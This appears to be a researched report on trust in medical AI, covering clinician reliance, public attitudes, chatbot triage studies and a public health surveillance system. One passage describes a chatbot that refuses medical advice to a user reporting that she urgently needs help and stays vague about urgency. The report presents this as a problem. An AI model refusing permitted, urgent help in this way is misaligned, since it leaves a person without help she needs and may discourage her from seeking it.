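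Researchers have planted errors in many experiments, including the nudge trial, but doing so to routinely check clinicians at work has so far only been recommended. The planted errors should be mistakes that the AI actually made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The tests should also include correct AI advice, or a clinician could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Clinicians who expect tests may check more carefully than usual, which might benefit patients but would make the tests overstate how well clinicians normally catch errors.

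## What clinicians' and patients' trust depends on

A hospital can test how far its clinicians rely on an AI tool by planting errors in the tool's advice. Most research on trust is based on what people say they think of AI, which can differ from what they do.

### Stated trust, reliance and reliability

Surveys often mix three things: whether people say they trust a tool, whether they act on its advice, and whether the advice is good enough to deserve trust. A questionnaire can measure what people say. Finding out whether they act on the advice requires a record of their decisions, and judging whether it deserves trust requires comparing it with what was right for the patient.

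The software that suggests vancomycin doses shows how each can be present without the other two:

| Situation | Says she trusts it | Follows it | It deserves trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor praises the software in a survey but works out every dose herself. It uses out-of-date kidney results. | Yes | No | No |
| Another doctor complains about the same faulty software but accepts all its doses on a busy night shift. | No | Yes | No |
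| The hospital fixes the fault, but a third doctor remembers the old version and ignores the new one. | No | No | Yes |

A survey would find trust only in the first case, although the patients in the second are in the most danger.

People may not know how much they rely on a tool. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 experiment in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with its misleading advice. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

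### What clinicians report

In January and February 2026, the AMA asked 1,692 American physicians which of 17 listed uses of AI they had incorporated into their practice. Of those who answered, 72% chose at least one, and another 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) adds these together and describes the 81% as reporting "any awareness or use". The press release, AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% use AI, more than double the 38% of 2023. On the same measure, use rose from 38% to 72%, which is still a large increase.

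Much of this use does not involve trusting AI with a diagnosis. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, which is more than twice the share who used AI to assist with diagnosis. The 30% that EMARKETER described as creating treatment plans also covers discharge instructions and progress notes, so some of this use is paperwork. About three-quarters of physicians said AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, but a physician could say this because AI helps write her notes, even if she ignores its diagnoses.

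Surveys that asked about trust directly got very different answers. In *Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*, 71% of health care workers trusted human experts more than AI to give a diagnosis, though 54% trusted AI at least as much as experts to design a diet and exercise programme. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia trusted AI recommendations, though 64% thought AI would always need human oversight. The two surveys' results cannot be compared directly, because the first compared AI with a human expert and the second asked about AI by itself. Most respondents to the first survey were also not physicians.

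*Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 31% of the 658 American emergency physicians surveyed used AI tools that their institution had not provided, such as ChatGPT. The respondents made up only 2% of their professional college's members, and physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Still, a hospital that monitors only its own software will miss this kind of use.

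### What might change clinicians' trust

Surveys show what physicians think would win their trust, while experiments show what changes their decisions. The two have mostly examined different conditions.

In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians thought it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it, while fewer than half thought a recommendation from colleagues was important. Validation therefore seems to raise stated trust, although the survey did not ask specifically about testing on the hospital's own patients. Local testing does not by itself make the software more accurate. The hospital can use the results to decide whether to buy the software and for which patients to switch it off, so patients benefit only if the hospital acts on them.

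**Explanations** can increase reliance on wrong advice, as the citations in Chanda's study seemed to, and Jabbour's heatmaps did not reliably improve accuracy. Janhonen and colleagues describe a study of heart tracings in which a wrong automated diagnosis made readers less accurate. The study recommended showing several possible diagnoses instead of one. This gives the reader a reason to compare them but will not help much if the right diagnosis is missing from the list.

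**Past errors.** A general warning did not protect clinicians in the chest X-ray study. But the cues in Qazi's nudge trial raised physicians' scores, and one of those cues marked particular recommendations as doubtful. Neither study tested how doctors respond after seeing the software harm one of their own patients, which might affect them much more than a warning.

**False alarms.** Clinicians may stop responding to alarms for good reason. Suppose a sepsis alert covers 1,000 patients, 20 of whom develop sepsis. It goes off for 16 of those 20 and for 98 other patients, so only 14% of its alarms are right. A nurse who dismissed every alarm would be right six times out of seven, but she would also dismiss the alarms for 16 patients with sepsis. If the hospital raised the alert's threshold, it might halve the false alarms but miss two more cases. About 22% of the alarms would then be right,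 giving staff more reason to respond. Whether patients did better would depend on how many more of the true alarms staff acted on.

**Seniority.** Less experienced readers were the easiest to mislead in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. Inexperience therefore seems to increase reliance on wrong advice, but it does not clearly increase stated trust. In the survey of health care workers, 75% of those under 30 rarely used AI at work, compared with 65% of all respondents, and the under-30s viewed its effect on their productivity, enjoyment and pay negatively. In the AMA survey, early-career physicians were more worried about losing their own skills than late-career ones (35% compared with 21%).

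**Liability.** Physicians ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. In a separate article on its survey findings, the AMA reports that more than 80% thought it important that they not be liable for an AI model's errors. Doctors can be blamed for following the software or for overriding it, so fear of liability could either increase or decrease their reliance on it, and is unlikely to make them more accurate.

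In the AMA survey, 55% of physicians wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted responsibility for adopting it. These figures don't show how physicians would use a tool they had helped to choose. They might notice before the purchase that it needs a measurement nobody on the ward records, but they might also be slower to admit that they had chosen badly. Physicians rated a channel for reporting problems even more highly, and it has a more obvious effect on accuracy because someone can fix the faults they report.

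### What the public accepts

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. Respondents could accept AI doing a task by itself, accept it only if a human did a final review, or reject it. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | AI on its own | AI with a human's final review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
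| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Deciding on an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |
| Diagnosing a patient | 3% | 47% | 41% |

Human review therefore raises the share open to AI diagnosis from 3% to 50%. Some of them would still be uneasy, since 60% of all respondents were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Even for refills, only 17% would let AI act alone, although Utah's pilot is moving toward allowing this.

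The phrase "final review" doesn't specify how thorough the review is. A patient may picture a radiologist studying the scan independently, while the hospital may provide one who has only seconds to accept the AI's answer. Much of the public's acceptance therefore depends on a review that a hospital can nominally provide without catching many errors.

People also prefer the doctor to go first. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 American adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 63% chose a physician working alone, 27% chose a physician who makes a diagnosis and then consults AI for a second opinion, and only 8% chose an AI diagnosis that a physician checks. That last arrangement is the closest to the one in Pew's question, but people can accept an arrangement without trusting it most.

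In the same survey, 94% said physician training in AI's limitations and errors was at least very important to their trust. Such training might reassure patients more than it protects them, since the trained physicians in Qazi's earlier trial still did worse with flawed advice.

Patients' trust in AI varies with the task. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians* reports a survey of men on active surveillance, the regular monitoring that Tomás chose for his prostate cancer. On a ten-point scale, their median trust was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in health care. For reading scans, it was 8 for radiologists and 7 for trained AI, and the median difference between each patient's two ratings was zero. The men were also highly willing to have AI assist with their care.

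Openness to AI in health care may be falling while its use rises. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that 42% of 1,007 adults were open to AI as part of their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024, and that 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. The polling company's own page, SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*, applies the 51% figure only to people who use AI, so the share of all adults may be smaller. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases in use among first-time users and people aged 45 and over.

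These trends are compatible. Someone may dislike the idea of a hospital using AI in her care and still ask a chatbot about a rash, because with the chatbot she decides when to ask and whether to follow its advice.

### Discrimination, age and income

Trust in medical AI depends heavily on trust in the institution that uses it. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a national survey of 2,039 American adults from mid-2023. About two-thirds had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who trusted the health system in general had about four times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. Knowing that AI can recommend treatments to doctors made no clear difference.

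In the survey, people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had about one-third lower odds of trusting their health system with AI. If 35% of patients without that experience trusted it, about 26% of otherwise similar patients with that experience would. This cannot prove that discrimination caused the difference. But a patient whom doctors have dismissed has a reason to doubt how the same institution will use software, and teaching her about AI does not remove it.

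Nong and Platt found no association between age and trust, and Pew Research Center found that young adults, often assumed to be keen on AI, have become more pessimistic since 2022 about its effect on patients' health. People with higher incomes were more open to AI in Pew's survey, but in Nong and Platt's they were less likely to trust their health system to use it responsibly. Both results could be right, because Pew asked about accepting AI for a task, while Nong and Platt asked about trusting an institution with it.

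### When the label changes and the advice does not

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) varied the stated source of medical advice in two experiments with 2,280 participants. Everyone read the same four answers to patients' questions, about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. The researchers told some participants that the answers came from a physician, others that they came from an AI chatbot, and the rest that they came from both.

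People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic under either AI label than under the physician label, but equally easy to understand. The differences were small. In the first experiment, if the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the physician label would rate reliability higher than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. The first experiment included about 60 nationalities and the second included only British participants, so the effect does not seem limited to one country, though the results do not show where it is strongest.

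Adding a physician to the label did not help. This seems to contradict the Pew survey, but Pew's respondents could compare AI alone with AI under human review, whereas each participant in the experiments saw only one label. The label "Physician and AI" may also have left people unsure who made the decision. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted such a combination more after being assured that humans would keep the final decision.

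Participants in the British experiment also said they were less willing to follow the advice under either AI label. Yet when the researchers offered a link to the supposed service, 19.3% saved it under the physician label, 18.5% under the AI label and 22.9% under the joint label. These differences could be due to chance. Saving a link is a much smaller commitment than taking a drug, but the result suggests that people may want to try a source they rate lower.

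### Convincing answers of doubtful accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, varied the words instead. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from an online health forum and had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. The researchers then showed members of the public a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and less accurate AI answers.

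People guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better than tossing a coin. Another group of about 100 people rated the answers without knowing that some came from AI:

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |

The less accurate AI answers therefore did about as well as the doctors' answers. However, the "low accuracy" group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so it was less inaccurate than the label suggests. The doctors had also written short, sometimes careless replies on a forum, so the study does not show that people would prefer AI to a doctor in a consultation. GPT-3 is long out of date, but newer models probably write more convincingly, including when they are wrong.

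The two sets of findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Reis and colleagues kept the text the same and changed its label, and trust fell. Shekar and colleagues compared different texts without a label, and the AI's text did well. People may distrust the idea of an AI doctor and still find its answer convincing when they read it.

Fluent wording is a likely reason, but the study does not prove it. Participants found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', but the two sets of answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or score on a standard readability formula. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so its scores do not show whether an answer was well organised.

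In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) told 1,502 American adults that health advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice was what most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Some was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

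On a five-point credibility scale, the nurse's advice averaged 3.53 and ChatGPT's 3.21. Expected advice averaged 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12. The two effects were about the same size, so expected advice from ChatGPT would be about as credible as surprising advice from a nurse. Describing the AI as a specialist made no difference. The gap between expected and surprising advice was more than twice as large for chest pain as for diet. This is worrying because people may be least willing to believe correct but surprising advice when the stakes are highest.

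The same experiment suggests that AI could reach some people who distrust doctors. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine considered the AI nurse more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.18) and they did not rate ChatGPT higher.

Source labels influence professionals too. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from experts' advice, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers below the doctors', while ratings from a different group who did not know the source showed no significant difference.

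A person can't tell from any of these cues whether the advice is right. A label lowers trust in good and bad advice alike, and smooth wording can raise trust in both.

### Whether telling patients protects their choice

Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. When the AMA survey asked physicians which of seven regulatory actions would increase their own trust, they ranked disclosure to patients last and patient consent just above it. This ranking does not show that they oppose telling patients.

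Doctors have a reason not to tell patients that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician based on a description. When the description mentioned AI, they considered the physician less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic, and were less willing to book an appointment, even if the AI was used only for administrative work. A doctor who is open about using AI may therefore lose patients to one who uses the same software and does not mention it. A rule requiring every practice to disclose its use of AI would remove that disadvantage.

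The best argument for telling patients when software has informed their care is that they have information the software lacks. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a discharge algorithm that sends home a patient who cannot walk on level ground, without accounting for the stairs to his flat. If staff told him that software had recommended his discharge, and what information it had used, he could mention the stairs before anyone called an ambulance to take him home.

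A line on a consent form saying that the hospital may use AI would not help the patient. He cannot test the software, and refusing it might mean waiting weeks for care. If the hospital treated his signature as acceptance of the risk, it would leave the person least able to judge the software responsible for judging it. The bare notice could also put him off good advice, since participants in the labelling experiments trusted identical, physician-checked answers less when they thought AI was involved.

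Imamu Tomlinson, an emergency physician who heads a company that promotes AI-enabled care, suggests a middle course in Tom's Guide's *AI could transform healthcare for the better*. He would tell patients when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis or treatment, but not about every tool that handles documentation in the background. These uses are hard to separate, because an AI summary of a patient's chart looks like documentation, but if it leaves out an allergy, the omission may change which drug the doctor prescribes.

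Disclosure protects a patient's choice if she can act on what she learns. A breast screening programme could tell a woman that software rated her mammogram as low risk, that no radiologist has looked at it, and that she can ask for one to review it. The programme would still have to test the software, because she has no way to find out how many cancers it misses.

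## Health advice people take from AI without a clinician

When someone describes a headache to a chatbot at home, nobody else checks the answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on voice assistants for self-diagnosis, points out that laypeople are not trained to interpret symptoms, weigh possible diagnoses or judge how reliable an answer is in their own case. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some chatbots' answers clearly higher than others', while ten laypeople rated them all about the same. That sample is tiny, but Shekar and colleagues similarly found that people trusted less accurate AI answers almost as much as accurate ones.

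### Who asks, and which products they use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) cites a 2024 survey in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month. Use has grown since then. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of one AI platform in which health and wellness was the most popular subject among people seeking personal guidance, accounting for over a quarter of those conversations. It also cites an analysis in which close to 20% of health-related chats were about symptoms or a particular condition.

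Some people ask AI for health advice more often than others. The 3,915 respondents in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) had an average age of 52 and rarely asked chatbots about health. On average, they considered AI-driven decisions in health care more risky than helpful.

Less is known about what people do after reading the answer. In the SSRS poll, about half of AI users had made an important health decision without consulting a professional, but the poll did not establish whether those decisions were good. Breda and colleagues also cite research finding that increases in online searches for a symptom predicted fewer outpatient visits for it. Some people may be looking up symptoms instead of seeing a doctor, but population-level data cannot show which people did this or whether they needed a doctor.

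OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health under assesses emergencies big study warns of safety risks*. The company calls it "a dedicated experience in ChatGPT designed for health and wellness", as quoted in You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*. OpenAI says it is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. But a user with chest pain will probably ask it whether to go to hospital, and the answer can do harm despite that stated purpose.

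Google has tested two narrower tools. SymptomAI, which ran inside the Fitbit app, interviewed people about their symptoms and listed possible causes, but only for participants who had agreed to join an experiment. The other, in the Google Health App, helps people prepare for an appointment, so a clinician still makes the diagnosis.

### The Oxford trial

The trial by Bean and colleagues, which Wachter cites against Emanuel, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a cold. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed which of five responses was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed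 the conditions that could plausibly explain each case.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom worked through up to two scenarios each. They had to choose a response and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

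The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly, without a participant in between.

| Model | Right response, given the full case | Relevant condition, given the full case | Relevant condition mentioned to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the LLM users named a relevant condition, that ratio would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

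On their web page about the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The result supports this for identifying the condition, but not for deciding where to seek care, which matters more for immediate safety. The LLMs made no clear difference to that decision, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

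Information was lost twice, first when participants described the case. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and participants supplied more symptoms later in just seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned the location, severity or frequency of the pain.

The second loss happened when participants used the answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, 38.7% of them relevant. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

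The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In another conversation, a user noticed that the model had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it to the right answer, so laypeople can sometimes correct an AI's errors.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores in a scenario did not predict how well people did in the same scenario. A developer that tests a health chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss both losses.

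### Whether real patients would do better

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study" in the reply that Wachter published. They object that participants were relaying someone else's symptoms, whereas a real patient could confirm the important details if the AI asked.

This could explain part of the first loss, because a participant can forget to type a detail that a real patient would know, such as where the pain is. But the control group read the same secondhand cases and still named relevant conditions more often. The objection also does little to explain the second loss, in which participants did not use a relevant condition the model had already mentioned. Real patients might take an alarming suggestion more seriously than participants paid £2.25, although fear can also lead people to dismiss one. Secondhand descriptions also occur outside the study, since parents and carers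 often describe someone else's symptoms.

Two conversations about the headache scenario show both sides of the dispute. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, so leaving it out mattered, as Emanuel and Baker-Butler would expect. But the symptoms both participants described can also mean meningitis, so the advice to lie down was dangerous even though GPT-4o hadn't been told the onset was sudden. It should at least have asked how the headache began.

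In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) had two experts assess 12 of the trial's longest conversations, using criteria developed for selecting medical students. The experts rarely saw a model ask targeted questions at the right time, and participants usually had to work out for themselves what was relevant.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply by citing two studies in which the AI did conduct the interview. SymptomAI tested how much this matters for people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users were randomly assigned to talk to one of five versions of the AI. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these followed the standard questions that doctors learn, and two chose their own.

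Breda and colleagues checked whether the AI's top five possible diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a clinician. The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The AI was 72% accurate when it chose its own questions and 78% accurate when it followed the standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

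These results support Emanuel and Baker-Butler's claim that an AI can get the information it needs from a real patient if it asks. But they also suggest that the go-between was not the only problem in the Oxford study, since people describing their own symptoms got less accurate answers when they led the conversation.

The study has important limits. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed 517 of these cases. Some participants may already have known their diagnosis when they started the chat, which could have influenced what they told the AI. The AI's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but these clinicians could not ask questions. The comparison covers only the lists, not what participants understood or did afterwards, so it does not test the second loss.

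### Newer models and emergencies

The models in the Oxford study are now at least two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this will necessarily help real users.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 versions each. For each version, it had to recommend staying at home, making a routine appointment, making an urgent appointment or going to the emergency department immediately. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of its answers about clear emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that ChatGPT Health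 recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

The 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 cases. ChatGPT Health answered 16 versions of each, and about 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. This is a serious failure on those four cases, but it does not mean the product misses half of all emergencies.

The way researchers ask the question also matters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave the cases to six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and models from the Claude and Gemini families, in formats ranging from a structured question to a message in ordinary language. Overall accuracy varied little, from 78.7% to 84.4%. But on the four clear emergencies, the share of answers that understated the urgency ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%.

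When a case included only symptoms, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough 103 times and too urgent 94 times. When it included objective data, the figures were 34 and 76. People at home usually have only symptoms to report, so a larger share of the errors they get will probably be the dangerous kind, advice that is not urgent enough.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that playing down the symptoms made ChatGPT Health much more likely to give less urgent advice (odds ratio 11.7). This weakens the assumption that real patients will give the AI a better account than the Oxford participants did, since a patient who doesn't want to make a fuss may describe chest pain as indigestion.

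### Vaccination, smoking, diet and exercise

Health promotion chatbots encourage people to get vaccinated, stop smoking, eat better or exercise. A single bad answer is less likely to cause an emergency, but the same mistake can reach many people. In April 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced S.A.R.A.H., a digital health promoter with a human-looking avatar. It uses generative AI to answer questions about topics such as diet, exercise, tobacco and stress, and WHO warned that its answers might not always be accurate.

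If a chatbot chooses from prewritten answers, a specialist can approve every sentence before users read it and correct a mistake in one place. An LLM composes a new answer each time, so the specialist can approve only its instructions, the documents it draws on and a sample of its answers.

When a health ministry changes the age at which it offers a vaccine, the editor of a scripted chatbot replaces one line. The team behind an LLM chatbot has to update the source document and then test the answer by asking the question in many different ways, because the model may still repeat the old age from its training data. The team also has to check that the chatbot uses the right country's schedule. One model made a similar mistake when it gave a British participant the Australian emergency number.

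A trial of such a chatbot should measure what people do. The labelling experiments included advice on quitting smoking but measured only ratings, stated intentions and whether people saved a link. Even counting the people who quit smoking can mislead if many participants drop out of the trial.

Trials of chatbots that help people quit smoking can mislead if they count only the people who reply at follow-up. In a hypothetical trial with 500 smokers in each group, 100 people in the chatbot group reply after six months and 40 have quit. In the comparison group, which got a leaflet, 250 reply and 50 have quit. Among those who replied, the chatbot seems twice as effective (40% against 20%). But if everyone who didn't reply is still smoking, the leaflet did slightly better (10% against 8%). Researchers should also confirm abstinence with a breath or saliva test, because people may say they have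 quit to please a friendly chatbot.

### What can replace the clinician's check

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern about software for patients, who may not recognise a wrong answer. The Oxford trial suggests that patients may also not know which facts to mention to the AI, whereas a clinician decides which ones matter before asking it.

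**Follow-up questions from the chatbot** have the best evidence, which comes from SymptomAI. They directly address the first loss and take the user only a few minutes to answer. Even that may be too long in an emergency, so the chatbot should ask about danger signs first and stop the interview if it finds one.

The second loss needs a different remedy. A chatbot could finish with one clear recommendation, then ask users what they plan to do and correct any misunderstanding. Nurses and doctors often do this when they explain a treatment. Researchers could test this approach by repeating the Oxford trial with and without the question about users' plans.

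**Emergency detection** is essential but unreliable so far. The test of ChatGPT Health also found that its crisis messages appeared inconsistently when cases described suicidal thoughts. Developers could add fixed rules that tell anyone who reports certain symptoms, such as chest pain with breathlessness, to call an ambulance. Such a rule would work consistently, but only if users mentioned the symptoms in words the software recognised, and it would send some people to hospital unnecessarily. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that their models made users overestimate urgency, but recommend watching for it, since even a small effect could overwhelm emergency departments if millions of people used the same chatbot.

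Refusing to give medical advice can leave someone worse off. In one conversation that Amelung and colleagues reproduce, a participant playing a new mother wrote that she needed urgent medical help. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and offered to help with something else. She persisted, describing exhaustion, breathlessness and nearly fainting, and eventually got a list of possible causes that included anaemia. When she asked whether her situation was urgent, the chatbot's answer was still vague. Someone more easily discouraged might have given up after the first reply. Refusal makes more sense when a user asks to change the dose of a prescribed drug, as long as the chatbot tells them whom to ask instead.

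Referral to a person is useful only if it is specific. "See a healthcare provider" leaves a user unsure whether to phone tonight or book an appointment for next month. A better referral would include which service to contact, how soon, and what changes would make the matter more urgent. It could also include a summary for the service, so that the patient did not have to explain the problem again.

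Some evidence suggests that AI can help patients prepare to see a clinician. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 American adults, compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that guided users through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe. Users of the guided versions also more often felt ready for their visit. However, users answered the survey right after the chat, so the study does not show whether the appointments went better or whether people without a doctor could get one.

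In a **professional audit**, clinicians review a sample of past conversations. This cannot help the people in those conversations unless someone contacts them, but it can reveal faults that no single user would notice.

Auditing conversations takes time. In the SymptomAI study, clinicians spent more than 250 hours on 517 conversations, or about half an hour each, though they did more than a routine audit would require. As in a hospital, auditors would need to look beyond a random sample to find rare dangers. They could add conversations that mention danger signs, including those in which the chatbot gave no warning.

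A transcript also ends before the user acts, so an auditor might approve a conversation in which the AI correctly suggested a clot in the lung without knowing that the user decided to wait until Monday to seek care. Following up with a sample of users a day or two later would show whether they understood the advice and acted on it.

Audits can go out of date too. Many health products run on another company's model, and Applied Clinical Trials notes that this company may change the model without the product's maker initiating the change. The maker would then have to repeat its emergency tests, because its clinicians approved conversations from the old version.

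## AI advice in public health agencies' decisions

A public health agency may use AI to help decide which outbreak to investigate, who gets a scarce vaccine first, or how to advise a government on children's health. These decisions cover whole populations, so they lack some of the checks that protect a single patient. Tomás could tell his doctor that he had seen radiation leave a friend diminished, but someone whom a formula ranks too low for a vaccine may not know that the formula exists.

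One error can also affect many people at once. If an agency accepts a wrong estimate of who is most at risk, it may send vaccine to the wrong groups in every district and find out only when it counts hospital admissions months later. Even then, it cannot be sure what would have happened under another plan. A radiology department can estimate its correction rate from thousands of scans, but an agency may plan the first weeks of a vaccination campaign only once a decade, so it has too few cases to make a similar estimate.

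The choice is also partly political. A vaccine plan can aim to prevent as many deaths as possible, which favours older people, or as many infections as possible, which favours people who have the most contact with infected patients. AI can estimate the results of each plan, but someone has to choose the aim.

### From a news report to a ministry

Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) is a WHO-led web platform that gathers news reports, social media posts and other public information about possible health threats. WHO says the platform processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day and sorts them by topic. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*.

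The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, uses EIOS to look for foreign outbreaks that could affect Germany. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, describe how a report travelled through the institute in 2023:

1. EIOS collected articles and labelled them automatically.
2. A filter that the team had set up let through articles from 56 chosen sources.
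3. Each weekday morning, one officer screened these articles, along with restricted official channels. She looked for signals such as an unusual event, a risk of international spread or high media interest in Germany.
4. She checked each signal against official sources and assessed what it could mean for Germany.
5. At a daily meeting, the team's six officers and its leader decided whether to report it.
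6. The team sent its reports to the Federal Ministry of Health.
7. Another team chose which signals to present at a weekly teleconference with the state health authorities and the armed forces.

People therefore made every decision after the second step, but only about what the filter had let through. Over six months the team reported 223 signals, and 27 of them (12%) reached the teleconference. It is less clear how often anyone acted on them. Only two of the six officers agreed that signals from EIOS lead to public health action, partly because the officers disagreed about whether informing a ministry counts as action.

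### Missed and false alerts

For two weeks in July 2023, an evaluator screened a much wider set of sources while the officer on duty worked as usual. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

| | 56 chosen sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals that appeared in time, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | about 2,200 |

The wider search would have found one more signal and gained about half a day, but at ten seconds an article, it would have taken 99 hours instead of three. Keeping the narrow filter was reasonable, especially because the four signals missing from both sets came from restricted official channels that the officer checked anyway.

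The 75% detection rate (95% confidence interval 53% to 88%) is probably too high. The 20 signals were the ones the team had reported, so an outbreak that nobody noticed could not count as a miss. A signal also counted as captured if an article about it was on the screen, whether or not the officer spotted it, so the study tested the filter more than the officer's use of it.

It also found that 21 of the 56 sources were inactive, although EIOS had marked only five of them as inactive. When a source stops working, an officer sees the same thing as when a country has no outbreaks.

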